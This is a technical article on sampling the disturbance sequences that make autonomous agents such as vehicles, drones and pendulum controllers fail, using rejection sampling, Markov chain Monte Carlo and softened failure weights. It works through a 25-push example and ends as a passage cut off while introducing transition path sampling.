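# Sampling the disturbance sequences that make an agent fail with Markov chain Monte Carlo

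## Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

Failure sampling is a group of simulation methods for studying the rare failures of an autonomous agent, such as a program that drives a truck, an autopilot, or a neural network that balances a pole. Engineers connect the agent to a simulator, which supplies the chance events of ordinary operation, like gusts of wind, sensor errors and the moves of other drivers. Most simulated runs end safely. The methods aim to collect the few that end in failure, with each kind of failure represented in proportion to its probability, so that common kinds appear more often than unusual ones.

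Much of this work uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples with a random walk. Nicholas Metropolis and his co-workers published the first version in 1953. According to the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, most Bayesian statisticians first learned of such methods from a 1990 paper by Gelfand and Smith. Testers of autonomous systems like the method because it doesn't require knowing the probability of failure in advance.

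### A run as a function of its random inputs

All the randomness in a simulated run comes from random numbers that the program draws as it goes. The disturbance sequence x is the vector of all these numbers, from the first time step to the last. Once x is fixed, the run is deterministic. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write this as s = f(x), where s is the series of states the simulation passes through and f covers both the agent and its surroundings. If the agent itself acts at random, x must include its random draws too. Hartmann (2024), in *Numerical Aspects of Large Deviations*, uses the same approach in physics, with a vector of the uniform random numbers that drive a simulation, and applies it to models of traffic and epidemics.

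The disturbance vector x soon gets long. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, tested a neural network that balances a pendulum for five seconds in 0.1-second steps. With one random torque per step, x has 50 entries. Their simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian uses six numbers per time step, four for errors in the car's view of the pedestrian and two for the pedestrian's acceleration.

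The nominal model p(x) is the probability density that the tester assumes for a disturbance sequence x in ordinary operation. The failure set contains every x whose run violates the safety requirement, for instance by ending in a collision. One simulator run is enough to check whether a given x is in the failure set.

A small example, simple enough to solve exactly, will serve throughout. A vehicle receives 25 sideways pushes, one per time step, each an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. Negative pushes go left and positive ones right. The vehicle does nothing to correct its course, and it fails if the pushes add up to 20 or more. The nominal density is

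$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-25/2}\, e^{-|x|^2/2},$$

where |x|² is the squared length of the sequence, meaning the sum of the 25 squared pushes. The sum of the pushes has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the sum divided by 5 is again standard normal, and failure means that this standard normal number reaches 4. That happens with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or once in about 31,600 runs.

### The failure distribution

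Take the nominal model, set it to zero on every safe sequence, and rescale what remains so that it totals one. The result is the failure distribution:

$$p(x \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}}{P(\text{fail})}, \qquad P(\text{fail}) = \int p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,dx.$$

The symbol **1**{x fails} equals 1 for a failing sequence and 0 for a safe one. Failing sequences keep their relative odds, so one that is ten times as likely as another in ordinary operation is also ten times as likely under this distribution.

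The denominator is the total probability of the failing sequences, which is the probability of failure. Lipkis and Agogino (2025) derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, as the probability of a sequence given that the run failed. One simulator run is enough to compute the numerator for any x, but the denominator is an integral over every possible sequence, and its value is unknown for a real system. It is known in the 25-push example only because the sum of normal variables has a known distribution.

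The results all depend on the nominal model, and the failure probability is especially sensitive to it. If the pushes had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of the 1 that the model assumes, the vehicle would fail with probability 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 13 times as often. The failures themselves would look much the same, with an average push of 0.86 instead of 0.845. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck planner with random errors in the perceived position of a neighbouring vehicle. They dealt with the dependence on the model by defining p(x) as the worst noise that the specification allows, without measuring the errors of real sensors. Their failure distribution therefore describes a truck whose sensors only just meet the requirement.

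### Finding, sampling and estimating

Falsification means finding any x, however improbable, that makes the agent fail. Most-likely failure analysis, a stricter version, means finding the failing x with the highest density p(x). Sampling means drawing many sequences from the failure distribution, so that their frequencies match those of real operation. Estimation means computing the failure probability P(fail).

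Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Delecki and colleagues criticize falsification methods for tending to converge on a single failing trajectory, either the most extreme or the most likely, and so missing the rest of the failure distribution. Even a perfect set of failure samples does not give the failure probability. One can know that the 25 pushes average 0.845 in a failing run without knowing whether such runs occur once in a thousand or once in a billion.

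The truck experiments of Warner and colleagues illustrate the difference. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. The team then tried adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning agent picks the sensor errors and earns reward for causing likely collisions. In evaluation, 94.6 per cent of its 300 runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.1 per cent for a second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous runs. However, the collisions from adaptive stress testing were vastly less likely to occur, with an average log-probability of about −2,870 under the nominal model, against −1,491 for the second method. The comparison is rough, because the log-probabilities add up only the steps before impact and the second average is based on about nine collisions. Still, an engineer who ranked the truck's weaknesses by how often adaptive stress testing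 found them would learn which failures the search tends to produce, not which are most likely to occur. Whether the second method samples failures in the right proportions is also unknown, since plain simulation produced no collisions to compare with.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample the failure distribution exactly. It draws a disturbance sequence x from the nominal model, runs the simulator, and keeps x only if the run fails.

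Rejection sampling draws exactly from the failure distribution. The chance that a run fails and has x in some region B is the nominal mass of the failing part of B. Dividing by P(fail), the chance that a run is kept, gives the mass that the failure distribution assigns to B. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning theory, proves that if the sampler stops after a fixed number of tries, any sample it returns is still an exact draw.

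Each failing sequence takes 1/P(fail) runs to find on average. In the 25-push example, that is about 31,600 runs for one failing sequence and about 3.2 million for a hundred. A tester who stops after 31,600 runs has a 37 per cent chance of having seen no failure, and needs about 95,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. These runs are quick when the simulator only adds 25 numbers. The truck simulations took about 47 seconds each (2,000 runs in a little over 26 hours), and at that speed it would take about 17 days to find one failure as rare as those in the 25-push example.

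Sampling is even harder when a failure needs several unlikely things at once, as real failures often do. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, a 2026 paper on falsification, analyzes a failure that needs a rare situation, with probability δ, and then a rare response to it, with probability ε. The expected number of runs grows as 1/(δε). If the situation occurs in one run in a thousand, and the response in one in a thousand of those, finding a failure takes a million runs on average. Hartmann illustrates the same problem with 50 tosses of a biased coin. He counted heads in 10⁴, 10⁶ and then 10⁸ simulated experiments. The larger samples followed the known distribution better in the middle but still didn't reach its far tails.

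The sampler wastes runs because it draws each sequence independently. When it finds a failing sequence after 31,600 runs, it doesn't use that sequence to choose the next one. A sequence that differs only slightly from a failing one will often fail too, and MCMC exploits this.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo from the beginning

A Markov chain is a series of random states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here each state is a whole disturbance sequence, and each step changes the sequence a little. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, we choose the rule for the steps so that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability under a target distribution π, which here is the failure distribution.

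For that to work, π must be stationary: if the present state is a draw from π, the next one must be too. The usual way to guarantee it is a condition called detailed balance. Write T(x′|x) for the probability density of a step from x to x′. Detailed balance holds if, for every pair of states,

$$\pi(x)\,T(x' \mid x) = \pi(x')\,T(x \mid x').$$

If a large number of walkers are distributed according to π and all move by the same rule, the equation means that the traffic from x to x′ equals the traffic back, so the walkers remain distributed according to π. Detailed balance is sufficient for this but not necessary. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives the example of a walker on the corners of a polygon who always moves one corner clockwise. Walkers spread evenly over the corners stay evenly spread, although all the traffic runs one way. But detailed balance is easy to enforce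 with a two-line recipe.

The recipe is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which Hastings published in 1970 as a generalisation of the 1953 method. From the present state x, draw a candidate x′ from any convenient move distribution q(x′|x), for instance by adding a little noise to each entry. Accept it with probability

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

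and otherwise stay at x and count x once more. The repeats matter, because the time that the chain spends in a place is how it records the probability there.

The acceptance step produces detailed balance. When the fraction for a move from x to x′ is below 1, the probability flow in that direction is π(x) q(x′|x) times the fraction, which equals π(x′) q(x|x′). The reverse move has the reciprocal fraction, which is above 1, so the sampler always accepts it and the flow is also π(x′) q(x|x′). The q terms correct for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other, and they cancel when proposals are symmetric.

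When π is the failure distribution, π(x′) and π(x) have the same denominator, P(fail), which cancels in the ratio π(x′)/π(x). If the moves are symmetric and the chain is already at a failing sequence, each step runs the simulator on the candidate x′ and rejects it if the run is safe. If the run fails, the candidate is accepted with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)). The chain therefore samples the failure distribution without needing the value of P(fail).

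In the 25-push example, the ratio p(x′)/p(x) is exp((|x|² − |x′|²)/2). Suppose the chain is at a failing sequence with squared length 42. A candidate whose pushes sum to 19.9 is safe, so the rule rejects it, whatever its density. A candidate that sums to 20.5 with squared length 43 fails, and the rule accepts it with probability e^(−1/2), about 0.61. If its squared length were 41, the rule would always accept it.

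*Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (Gideoni and Gal, 2026) describes MCMC as a sequential, local form of rejection sampling. In the example, if the move ignored the present state and drew a new sequence from the nominal model, the densities would cancel, and the rule would accept every failing candidate and reject every safe one. This would be rejection sampling, with the chain staying in place for about 31,600 runs at a time. A local move could instead add to each push an independent normal amount with standard deviation 0.2, which would shift the sum with a standard deviation of 1. From a failing sequence whose sum is 21.1, about 87 per cent of such candidates also fail.

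This gain comes with two drawbacks. The first is burn-in, the initial steps before the chain reaches the regions where the target has its mass. The chain has to begin at a failing sequence, which may be a very atypical one. For example, a single push of 20 followed by 24 pushes of zero makes the vehicle fail, but its squared length is 400 and its density is negligible even compared with other failures. A chain that starts there needs many steps to replace the one large push with 25 modest ones, and all the states on the way are failures that one would never see in practice. Users discard these states, but *Metropolis Sampling* (2017) notes that the length of the burn-in is generally unknown, so it is hard to decide how many to discard.

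Successive states are correlated because each is a small alteration of the last, so a thousand consecutive states hold less information than a thousand independent draws. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average with the same precision. If ρₖ is the correlation between states k steps apart, n states are equivalent to n/(1 + 2Σρₖ) independent draws. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and decays by the same factor at each further step, 19 states are equivalent to one independent draw. That chain would need 19 simulator runs for each independent draw, where rejection sampling needs 31,600. With a correlation of 0.99, it would need 199.

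Detailed balance ensures that the chain preserves the target distribution, but convergence also requires that the moves can lead from any failing region to any other. The hard edge of the failure set makes it difficult to move between regions. A chain that starts among safe sequences also has nothing to guide it toward failure, because the target is zero for all of them. Many samplers therefore use a softened target, whose weight rises smoothly as a run nears failure.

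### The most likely failure is not a typical one

The 25-push example can be solved completely, and any sampler should reproduce the answers. Given failure, the sum of the pushes averages 21.1, barely past the threshold, because larger overshoots are much rarer. By symmetry, each push averages a twenty-fifth of that, 0.845.

The most likely failing sequence has the smallest squared length of all sequences that sum to at least 20. Its pushes are all 0.8, so its squared length is 25 × 0.64 = 16. A typical failing sequence has a squared length of about 42. The squared length has two parts. The first is the square of the pushes' sum divided by 25, which averages 17.9 given failure. The second comes from the 24 directions in which the pushes can change without changing their sum. Failure depends only on the sum, so the pushes vary in these directions as they do in any ordinary run, which contributes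 24 on average.

| | Ordinary runs | Failing runs | Most likely failing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the pushes | 0 | 21.1 | 20 |
| Average push | 0 | 0.845 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of a push | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Average squared length | 25 | 41.9 | 16 |

The most likely failure has a probability density e¹³ (about 440,000) times that of a failing sequence with squared length 42. But the failing sequences near it occupy so little volume that fewer than one failing run in a trillion has a squared length below 17. Similarly, the most likely ordinary run has no pushes at all, yet it will never occur in practice.

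The two kinds of failure would also look different to an engineer. In the most likely failure, a constant push of 0.8 moves the vehicle steadily sideways. In a typical failure, the 25 pushes vary almost as much as they do in normal operation, about five of them go in the opposite direction, and only their average reveals the cause. The most likely failure has nearly the same average but doesn't show this variation.

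This distinction affects how to start a chain. Lipkis and Agogino first train a reinforcement learning agent to find the most likely failure, then start their chain there. They reason that this point lies in the region of highest probability mass, which would make burn-in unnecessary. Their first test resembles the 25-push example. A drone's altitude takes five random steps with a standard deviation of one metre, and the drone fails if it drops 15 metres. The probability of failure is 9.85 × 10⁻¹², so plain simulation would need about 10¹¹ runs to see one. With only five steps their reasoning nearly holds, since the most likely failure has squared length 45 and the average over failing runs is about 51. For 25 pushes the figures are 16 and 42. In both cases the gap is roughly the number of steps plus one. In a long simulation, starting from the most likely failure avoids the search for a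 first failing run, but the chain's early states are still far too smooth. They don't count as samples until the chain has picked up the usual random variation in all the other directions.

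## Softened failure conditions that a sampler can follow

The failure distribution gives no guidance to a chain that starts at a safe run, because every safe sequence has zero density. For a move between two safe sequences, the ratio of densities in the acceptance step is 0/0. If the chain rejects all such moves, it stays at its starting point until it happens to propose a failure. If it accepts them all, it wanders without regard to the nominal model. In the 25-push example, a sequence whose pushes sum to 19.9 has the same density as one whose pushes sum to −10, although a small change would make the first a failure.

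Gradients don't help either. A gradient-based sampler follows the gradient of the log density, but safe sequences have zero density, so their log density is minus infinity and has no gradient. Failing sequences do have a gradient, but it comes only from the nominal model. In the example, it pulls every push toward zero, so a chain that follows it soon proposes a safe sequence, and the acceptance step rejects the move.

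A softened target avoids this with a weight w(x) that rises as a run nears failure:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,w(x).$$

The softened weight is never zero, so the chain can start anywhere and the acceptance ratio is always defined. However, some of the draws are safe runs.

### Distance to failure

To build such a weight, the tester needs a measure of how close a safe run came to failing. Lipkis and Agogino use a distance to failure, which is never negative and equals zero when the system fails. The distance for a whole run is its lowest value at any step. For software that keeps aircraft apart, they suggest the smallest separation between any two aircraft. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists this kind of miss distance among the common choices.

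Delecki and colleagues measure how far the pendulum stayed from a tilt of 0.5 radians, beyond which the motor can't overcome gravity. For the car, they use its smallest gap to the pedestrian. In the 25-push example, the distance is how far the sum falls short of 20, D(x) = max(0, 20 − sum).

A distance like this measures only the visible outcome of the simulation. Two aircraft can be far apart even when a small input error would make the onboard software issue a disastrous command. Such a run counts as safe by this measure, so a chain guided by the distance does not tend to stay near that run.

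### Weights that treat all failures alike

Delecki and colleagues replace the hard condition with a normal density in the distance, with mean zero and variance ε. Up to a constant factor, the weight is

$$w(x) = e^{-D(x)^2/(2\varepsilon)}.$$

Failing runs have D = 0, so they all have weight 1. Reducing ε brings the target closer to the failure distribution but gives the chain a steeper slope to follow.

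The fraction of draws that fail is the failing runs' share of the total mass. Failing runs have a mass of P(fail) times their average weight, and safe runs have a mass of P(safe) times theirs. If failures have weight 1, half the draws fail only when the average weight of a safe run is about P(fail).

Delecki and colleagues illustrate their weight with a single standard normal number s and failure when |s| exceeds 5. By symmetry it is enough to look at the positive side, where the failing mass is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the safe mass is

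$$\int_{-\infty}^{5} \frac{e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(5-s)^2/(2\varepsilon)}\,ds = \sqrt{v}\; e^{-25/(2(1+\varepsilon))}\;\Phi(5\sqrt{v}), \qquad v = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.302 × 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.934 = 3.27 × 10⁻⁶, so about 8 per cent of the draws fail. For ε = 0.01 it is 0.0995 × 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.691 = 2.90 × 10⁻⁷, and about 50 per cent fail.

These two values are the ends of the range that worked well in their experiments. In the 25-push example they give 71 and 90 per cent. The difference comes mostly from scale: the sum of the pushes has a standard deviation of 5, so a given ε is a much narrower band there. A width that suits one simulator is a poor guide to the right width for another, so some testers set it from the spread of the measured quantity in ordinary runs.

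In the paper's three experiments, 98 per cent of the draws failed for the pendulum, 78 per cent for the car and 16 per cent for a simulated lunar lander, compared with 0.3, 0.05 and 0.003 per cent under plain simulation. The pendulum figure is too high for ε = 0.1, the upper end of the paper's range. The pendulum's distance from failure can't exceed 0.5 radians, so at that ε even a run in which it never moves keeps a weight of e^(−1.25), or 0.29. With a failure probability of 0.3 per cent, at most about 1 per cent of the draws should then fail. Either ε was much smaller, or the chains stayed in the failure region and hadn't yet visited the safe runs as often as they should. A high share of failing draws is therefore weak evidence that a chain has converged.

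Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use an exponential barrier instead:

$$w(x) = e^{-\beta D(x)}.$$

The target is the nominal model at β = 0 and approaches the failure distribution as β grows without limit. The method starts at β = 0 and raises β in stages, using the current draws to choose each new value.

For the 25 pushes, the barrier has a simple effect. On the safe side, each push contributes −x²/2 from the nominal model and +βx from the barrier, which together equal −(x − β)²/2 plus a constant. So below the threshold, the softened target is the nominal model with the average push moved from 0 to β. The safe mass is

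$$e^{-20\beta + 12.5\beta^2}\,\Phi(4-5\beta),$$

and the failing mass is always 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

| β | Safe mass | Share of draws that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3% |
| 1 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 27% |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72% |
| 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 92% |

At β = 0.5 the sums cluster around 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, well short of the threshold of 20. When β is 0.8 or higher, the barrier is strong enough to keep the draws close to the threshold.

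Lipkis and Agogino use the same barrier but control its strength with a different parameter, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. Their weight is exp(βD/ln θ), so the barrier's strength is −β/ln θ. This is zero at θ = 0, equals β at θ = 0.37 and reaches 9.5β at θ = 0.9.

An older method, multilevel splitting, also approaches failure in stages but uses a hard condition at each one. In the example, it might first require a sum of at least 5, then 10, and so on up to 20. Sinha and colleagues prefer the smooth barrier because, unlike a hard condition, it lets the sampler use the gradient of the safety measure.

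The exponential barrier pulls on each push with strength β at any distance from the threshold, while the Gaussian weight pulls with strength D/ε, which shrinks as the chain nears the threshold. With ε = 1, the Gaussian pull is 20 when the pushes sum to zero and only 0.1 when they sum to 19.9. Near the threshold it is weaker than the nominal model's pull back toward zero, so the peak of the Gaussian target always lies on the safe side. In the example, that peak is at a sum of 500/(25 + ε), or 19.2 for ε = 1. The barrier's peak is on the threshold when β is at least 0.8.

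The barrier has a kink there because its slope drops abruptly from β to zero. Sinha and colleagues argue that the kink does not affect the long-run distribution. A chain lands exactly on the kink with probability zero, and the acceptance step corrects for moves that cross it.

### Weights that grow with severity

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, drop the failure condition altogether. They assume a cost J(x) that is high when a run goes badly, and sample from

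$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{J(x)}.$$

The logarithm of this target, J(x) + log p(x), is called the risk-adjusted cost. It is higher for runs that are more costly or more likely. Because the target has no failure threshold, the worse of two equally likely runs always has more weight.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, a later version of the method, bring back a threshold J\*:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-[J^* - J(x)]_+}.$$

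The bracket [z]₊ is an exponential linear unit, which equals z when z is positive and e^z − 1 when z is negative. A safe run, with J below the threshold J\*, therefore has weight e^(−(J\* − J)). A failing run has weight e^(1 − e^(−(J − J\*))), which rises from 1 at the threshold toward a limit of e, about 2.72, as the failure becomes more severe.

In the 25-push example, let the cost be the sum of the pushes and the threshold be 20. RADIUM then gives a safe run the same weight as the exponential barrier at β = 1. Dawson and Fan's weight for a safe run is also the same, apart from a constant factor e²⁰ that doesn't affect the target. The three weights differ only for failures.

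| Weight | Failing run, relative to one at the threshold | Share of draws that fail | Average sum of failing draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ε = 1 | 1 | 31% | 21.1 |
| Exponential barrier, β = 1 | 1 | 27% | 21.1 |
| RADIUM | 1 to 2.72 | 39% | 21.4 |
| Dawson and Fan | grows without limit | 84% | 26.4 |

The true average is 21.1. Dawson and Fan's target yields the most failures, but its failures exceed the threshold by 6.4 on average, compared with 1.1 for real failures.

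The cost also needs the right scale, which the formula e^J does not set. If the cost were a fifth of the sum, the draws would centre on a sum of 5, and about one in 740 would fail. If it were twice the sum, they would centre on 50 and practically all would fail, but with sums that no vehicle would ever meet. The costs in Dawson and Fan's tasks vary just as widely. For an F-16 that must avoid the ground, a crash has a cost of 15 or more and level flight high above the ground has a cost close to zero, so the formula multiplies the density of a crash by at least e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. For a robot arm pushing a bottle aside, a push too weak to move it scores 1 and a clean push scores 0, so the factor is only about 2.7.

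RADIUM depends on units in the same way, and it can't compensate by sharpening the weight, because the factor τ that multiplies the exponent rises during the run but never exceeds 1. Suppose safe runs are 3 cost units below the threshold and failure has probability 10⁻⁴. The safe mass is then 0.9999 × e⁻³ = 0.0498, and the failing mass is at most 10⁻⁴ × 2.72 = 0.00027. At most about 0.5 per cent of the draws fail, although Dawson and colleagues interpret the target as the distribution of conditions given that a failure occurred. If the tester multiplied the cost by 4, the safe weight would drop to e⁻¹² and at least 94 per cent of the draws would fail.

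A weight can have little effect when the cost has a narrow range, as in one of RADIUM's benchmarks. Three robots search an arena for five others, which try to stay hidden, and the threshold is −0.1. If the cost is the one Dawson and Fan give for this task, it adds up distances in metres, each reduced by a sensing range of 0.25 m. No safe run can then score more than about 1.6 below the threshold, so every safe run keeps a weight of at least 0.2. Such a target raises the odds of drawing a failure by a factor of about 13 at most. That may be enough when hidden robots often escape, but it would barely help with a failure as rare as the one in the 25-push example.

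### Recovering the failure distribution

Samples from a softened target are easy to correct because the tester knows the weight of every draw. The tester first discards the safe draws. The remaining draws have a density proportional to p(x)w(x) on the failure set. If w is the same for every failure, it cancels when the density is normalized, leaving exactly the failure distribution. This holds for the Gaussian weight and the exponential barrier at any width. The chain produces 27 failures per hundred draws at β = 1 and 72 at β = 3, but the failures average 21.1 in both cases. So if the failing draws look different at two widths, at least one of the chains hasn't converged.

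If w varies among failures, discarding isn't enough. Each failing draw must also count in proportion to 1/w(x), which undoes the preference for severe runs. The average of any quantity g over the failure distribution is then

$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)/w(x_i)}{\sum_i 1/w(x_i)},$$

where the sums run over the failing draws. The price is precision, since a few draws with large corrections can dominate the sums. With uᵢ = 1/w(xᵢ), the effective sample size is (Σuᵢ)²/Σuᵢ².

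Reweighting RADIUM's failures loses little of the sample. Their weights differ by at most a factor of 2.72, so the effective sample size is at least 79 per cent of the number of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses a milder logistic weight, which rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. A severe failure therefore counts up to twice as much as a marginal one. Discarding the non-failures without reweighting would leave a slight excess of severe failures, while reweighting keeps the effective sample size at 89 per cent or more.

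In the 25-push example, a thousand independent draws from Dawson and Fan's target contain about 840 failures, but after reweighting the sample is equivalent to only about 120 draws from the failure distribution. That is still far better than rejection sampling. If the cost is twice the sum, however, a billion draws are equivalent to about five, because nearly all of them have sums around 50 and the most likely failures, with sums just past 20, hardly ever appear.

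### The case for severity

Dawson and Fan wanted failures to repair a policy against, so they didn't try to sample failures in their natural proportions. For repair, a severe failure with a reasonable probability is more useful than a marginal one. Like Delecki and colleagues, Dawson and colleagues object to searching for only the worst or only the most likely failure, and they add that such searches lead to over-cautious behaviour. Their target balances likelihood and severity.

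Another argument for softening the condition is that many systems have no natural line between safe and failed. In the power-grid task of both papers, the cost combines the price of electricity with a penalty for each violated limit on voltage or power. RADIUM sets the failure threshold at 4 for a small grid and 6 for a larger one. These thresholds have to be chosen, and under a hard condition a run just below the threshold doesn't count at all, while a run just above it counts as much as a blackout.

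Severity also matters for expected harm. Suppose a vehicle scrapes a kerb once in a thousand trips and has a serious crash once in a hundred thousand, and the crash is a thousand times as harmful. The failure distribution contains a hundred scrapes for every crash. A target weighted by harm contains ten crashes for every scrape, in proportion to the total harm each causes. An engineer with a limited repair budget would want the harm-weighted sample.

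This argument holds only if the weight measures harm. With e^J, each extra unit of cost must multiply the harm by 2.72, and neither paper claims that its costs have this property. Both papers compare their samplers mainly with optimisers, and neither tests the severity-weighted target against a sampler for the plain failure distribution, so their results support sampling more than they support this weight. A tester who cares about harm can get the same benefit with fewer hidden assumptions by giving all failures the same weight during sampling, then weighting each draw by an explicit estimate of its harm. But if the worst failures are so rare that a chain on the failure distribution never reaches them, the target itself must include the severity weight.

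## Chains that only run the simulator

A black-box sampler runs the simulator on a disturbance sequence and observes the outcome. Each step of the chain requires a run, so the move (the rule that turns the current sequence into a candidate) should use runs efficiently. Large moves usually lead to a safe run, while small ones barely change the sequence.

### Adding noise to every push

The random-walk step adds an independent normal amount to each entry:

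$$x' = x + \sigma\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I).$$

Because the step is symmetric, the chain accepts a failing candidate x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)). With a softened target, the ratio also includes the weights of the two runs.

In the 25-push example with σ = 0.2, the 87 per cent of candidates that still fail must also pass this test. The added noise raises the squared length by 25 × 0.04 = 1 on average. Starting from a failing sequence with sum 21.1 and squared length 42, the chain accepts about half of all candidates.

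The density test becomes much harder to pass as runs get longer, because every entry adds to the squared length. At σ = 0.2, the test alone passes about 62 per cent of candidates with 25 entries, 11 per cent with 250, and fewer than one in a million with 2,500. To keep the acceptance rate steady, the tester has to shrink σ in proportion to one over the square root of the number of entries. Hu, Yao and Li (2015) note in *On an adaptive preconditioned Crank-Nicolson MCMC algorithm for infinite dimensional Bayesian inferences* that many standard chains become arbitrarily slow as the discretisation gets finer. Simulating the same five seconds in smaller time steps therefore slows the chain down, even though the agent is no harder to test.

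Lipkis and Agogino draw the added noise from the nominal model, which in the 25-push example means σ = 1. The chain would then accept fewer than one candidate in a hundred, compared with roughly 6 per cent in their five-step altitude problem. Their second test is a multirotor drone that must hover inside a square. A sign error in its hand-written controller leaves narrow diagonal corridors where the controller makes no correction. Learning the starting path took about 10,000 runs, and the chain then used 10 million. Plain simulation with the same number of runs found no failures. The sampled paths still showed some of the learned starting path's asymmetries, which faded only gradually, as they would in a chain that rarely accepts its candidates.

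Structural engineers had already met this problem in subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001. The method estimates small failure probabilities with a form of multilevel splitting and runs a chain at each level. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), Au and Beck found that the original Metropolis step produced very highly correlated states in high dimensions. They instead applied the density test to each push separately. The sampler proposes a new value x′ᵢ for each push xᵢ and accepts it with probability min(1, φ(x′ᵢ)/φ(xᵢ)), where φ is the standard normal density. Otherwise it keeps the old value. After testing every push, it runs the simulator once on the assembled sequence and keeps the sequence if the run fails.

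The entry-by-entry tests already preserve the nominal model, so the final decision doesn't depend on p(x). With σ = 1, about 70 per cent of the pushes change at each step, and roughly one assembled candidate in eight still makes the agent fail. The ordinary random walk accepts fewer than one candidate in a hundred at the same σ. The repair works only when the entries are independent under the nominal model, or when the tester can rewrite them in terms of independent ones.

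### Shrinking the sequence and adding fresh noise

The preconditioned Crank-Nicolson step removes the density test altogether when the nominal model is Gaussian. It shrinks the present sequence slightly and fills the gap with fresh noise:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-h^2}\;x + h\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I).$$

The noise fraction h lies between 0 and 1. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025), a paper on optimisation, uses a modified version of the algorithm and credits the original to Cotter and colleagues (2013).

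If x is a draw from the standard normal distribution, so is x′, since the variances add to (1 − h²) + h² = 1. The step also satisfies detailed balance. Multiplying the density of x by the density of a move from x to x′ gives

$$p(x)\,q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|x|^2 + |x'|^2 - 2\sqrt{1-h^2}\;x \cdot x'}{2h^2}\right),$$

which doesn't change when x and x′ trade places. The Metropolis-Hastings ratio therefore reduces to the ratio of the weights. For the failure distribution, the chain accepts the candidate exactly when the new run fails. For a softened target it accepts with probability min(1, w(x′)/w(x)). With an exponential barrier of strength 1, for instance, a candidate whose pushes sum to 19 has a 37 per cent chance of replacing a failure. This lets the chain leave the failure set and return to it somewhere else.

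In the 25-push example, a candidate's sum is normal with mean √(1 − h²) times the old sum and standard deviation 5h. From a failure with sum 21.1, this gives:

| Noise fraction h | Mean of the new sum | Standard deviation of the new sum | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.003% |

At h = 1 the candidate keeps nothing of the old sequence, so the method is rejection sampling again. At h = 0.1 the high acceptance rate is misleading, because an accepted candidate keeps 99.5 per cent of the old pattern of pushes. Most failures also lie closer to the threshold than 21.1, and the acceptance rate averaged over all failures is 83 per cent. The chain at h = 0.1 needs about 480 runs for each independent draw of the pattern. At h = 0.5 it rejects about three candidates in four but needs only about 60 runs per independent draw,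 so tuning the sampler for the highest acceptance rate would select the slower chain.

The acceptance rates don't depend on the number of entries. If 2,500 pushes, each a tenth of the original size, replaced the 25, their sum would have the same distribution and all three rates would stay the same, whereas the random walk with σ = 0.2 would reject almost every proposal. *Ensemble sampler for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2020) likewise notes that the average acceptance probability stays above zero however fine the discretisation, but adds that the method can converge slowly. In the example, one reason is that the sum of the pushes forces h to be small, and the step uses the same h for the 24 directions that don't affect the sum.

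The formula assumes normal disturbances. Other independent noise needs a transformation first, for example from a standard normal number to a uniform one and then to the distribution the simulator needs.

### Keeping the start of a run and regenerating the rest

The third move comes from chemical physics, where the rare event is a reaction. A molecule may stay in one stable arrangement for a very long time, then cross quickly to another. Transition path sampling starts from one such crossing and generates "a Monte Carlo random walk in the path space", in the words of *Conditioned Langevin Dynamics enables efficient sampling of transition paths* (2016). The requirement that a path start in one arrangement and end in the other corresponds to the failure condition.

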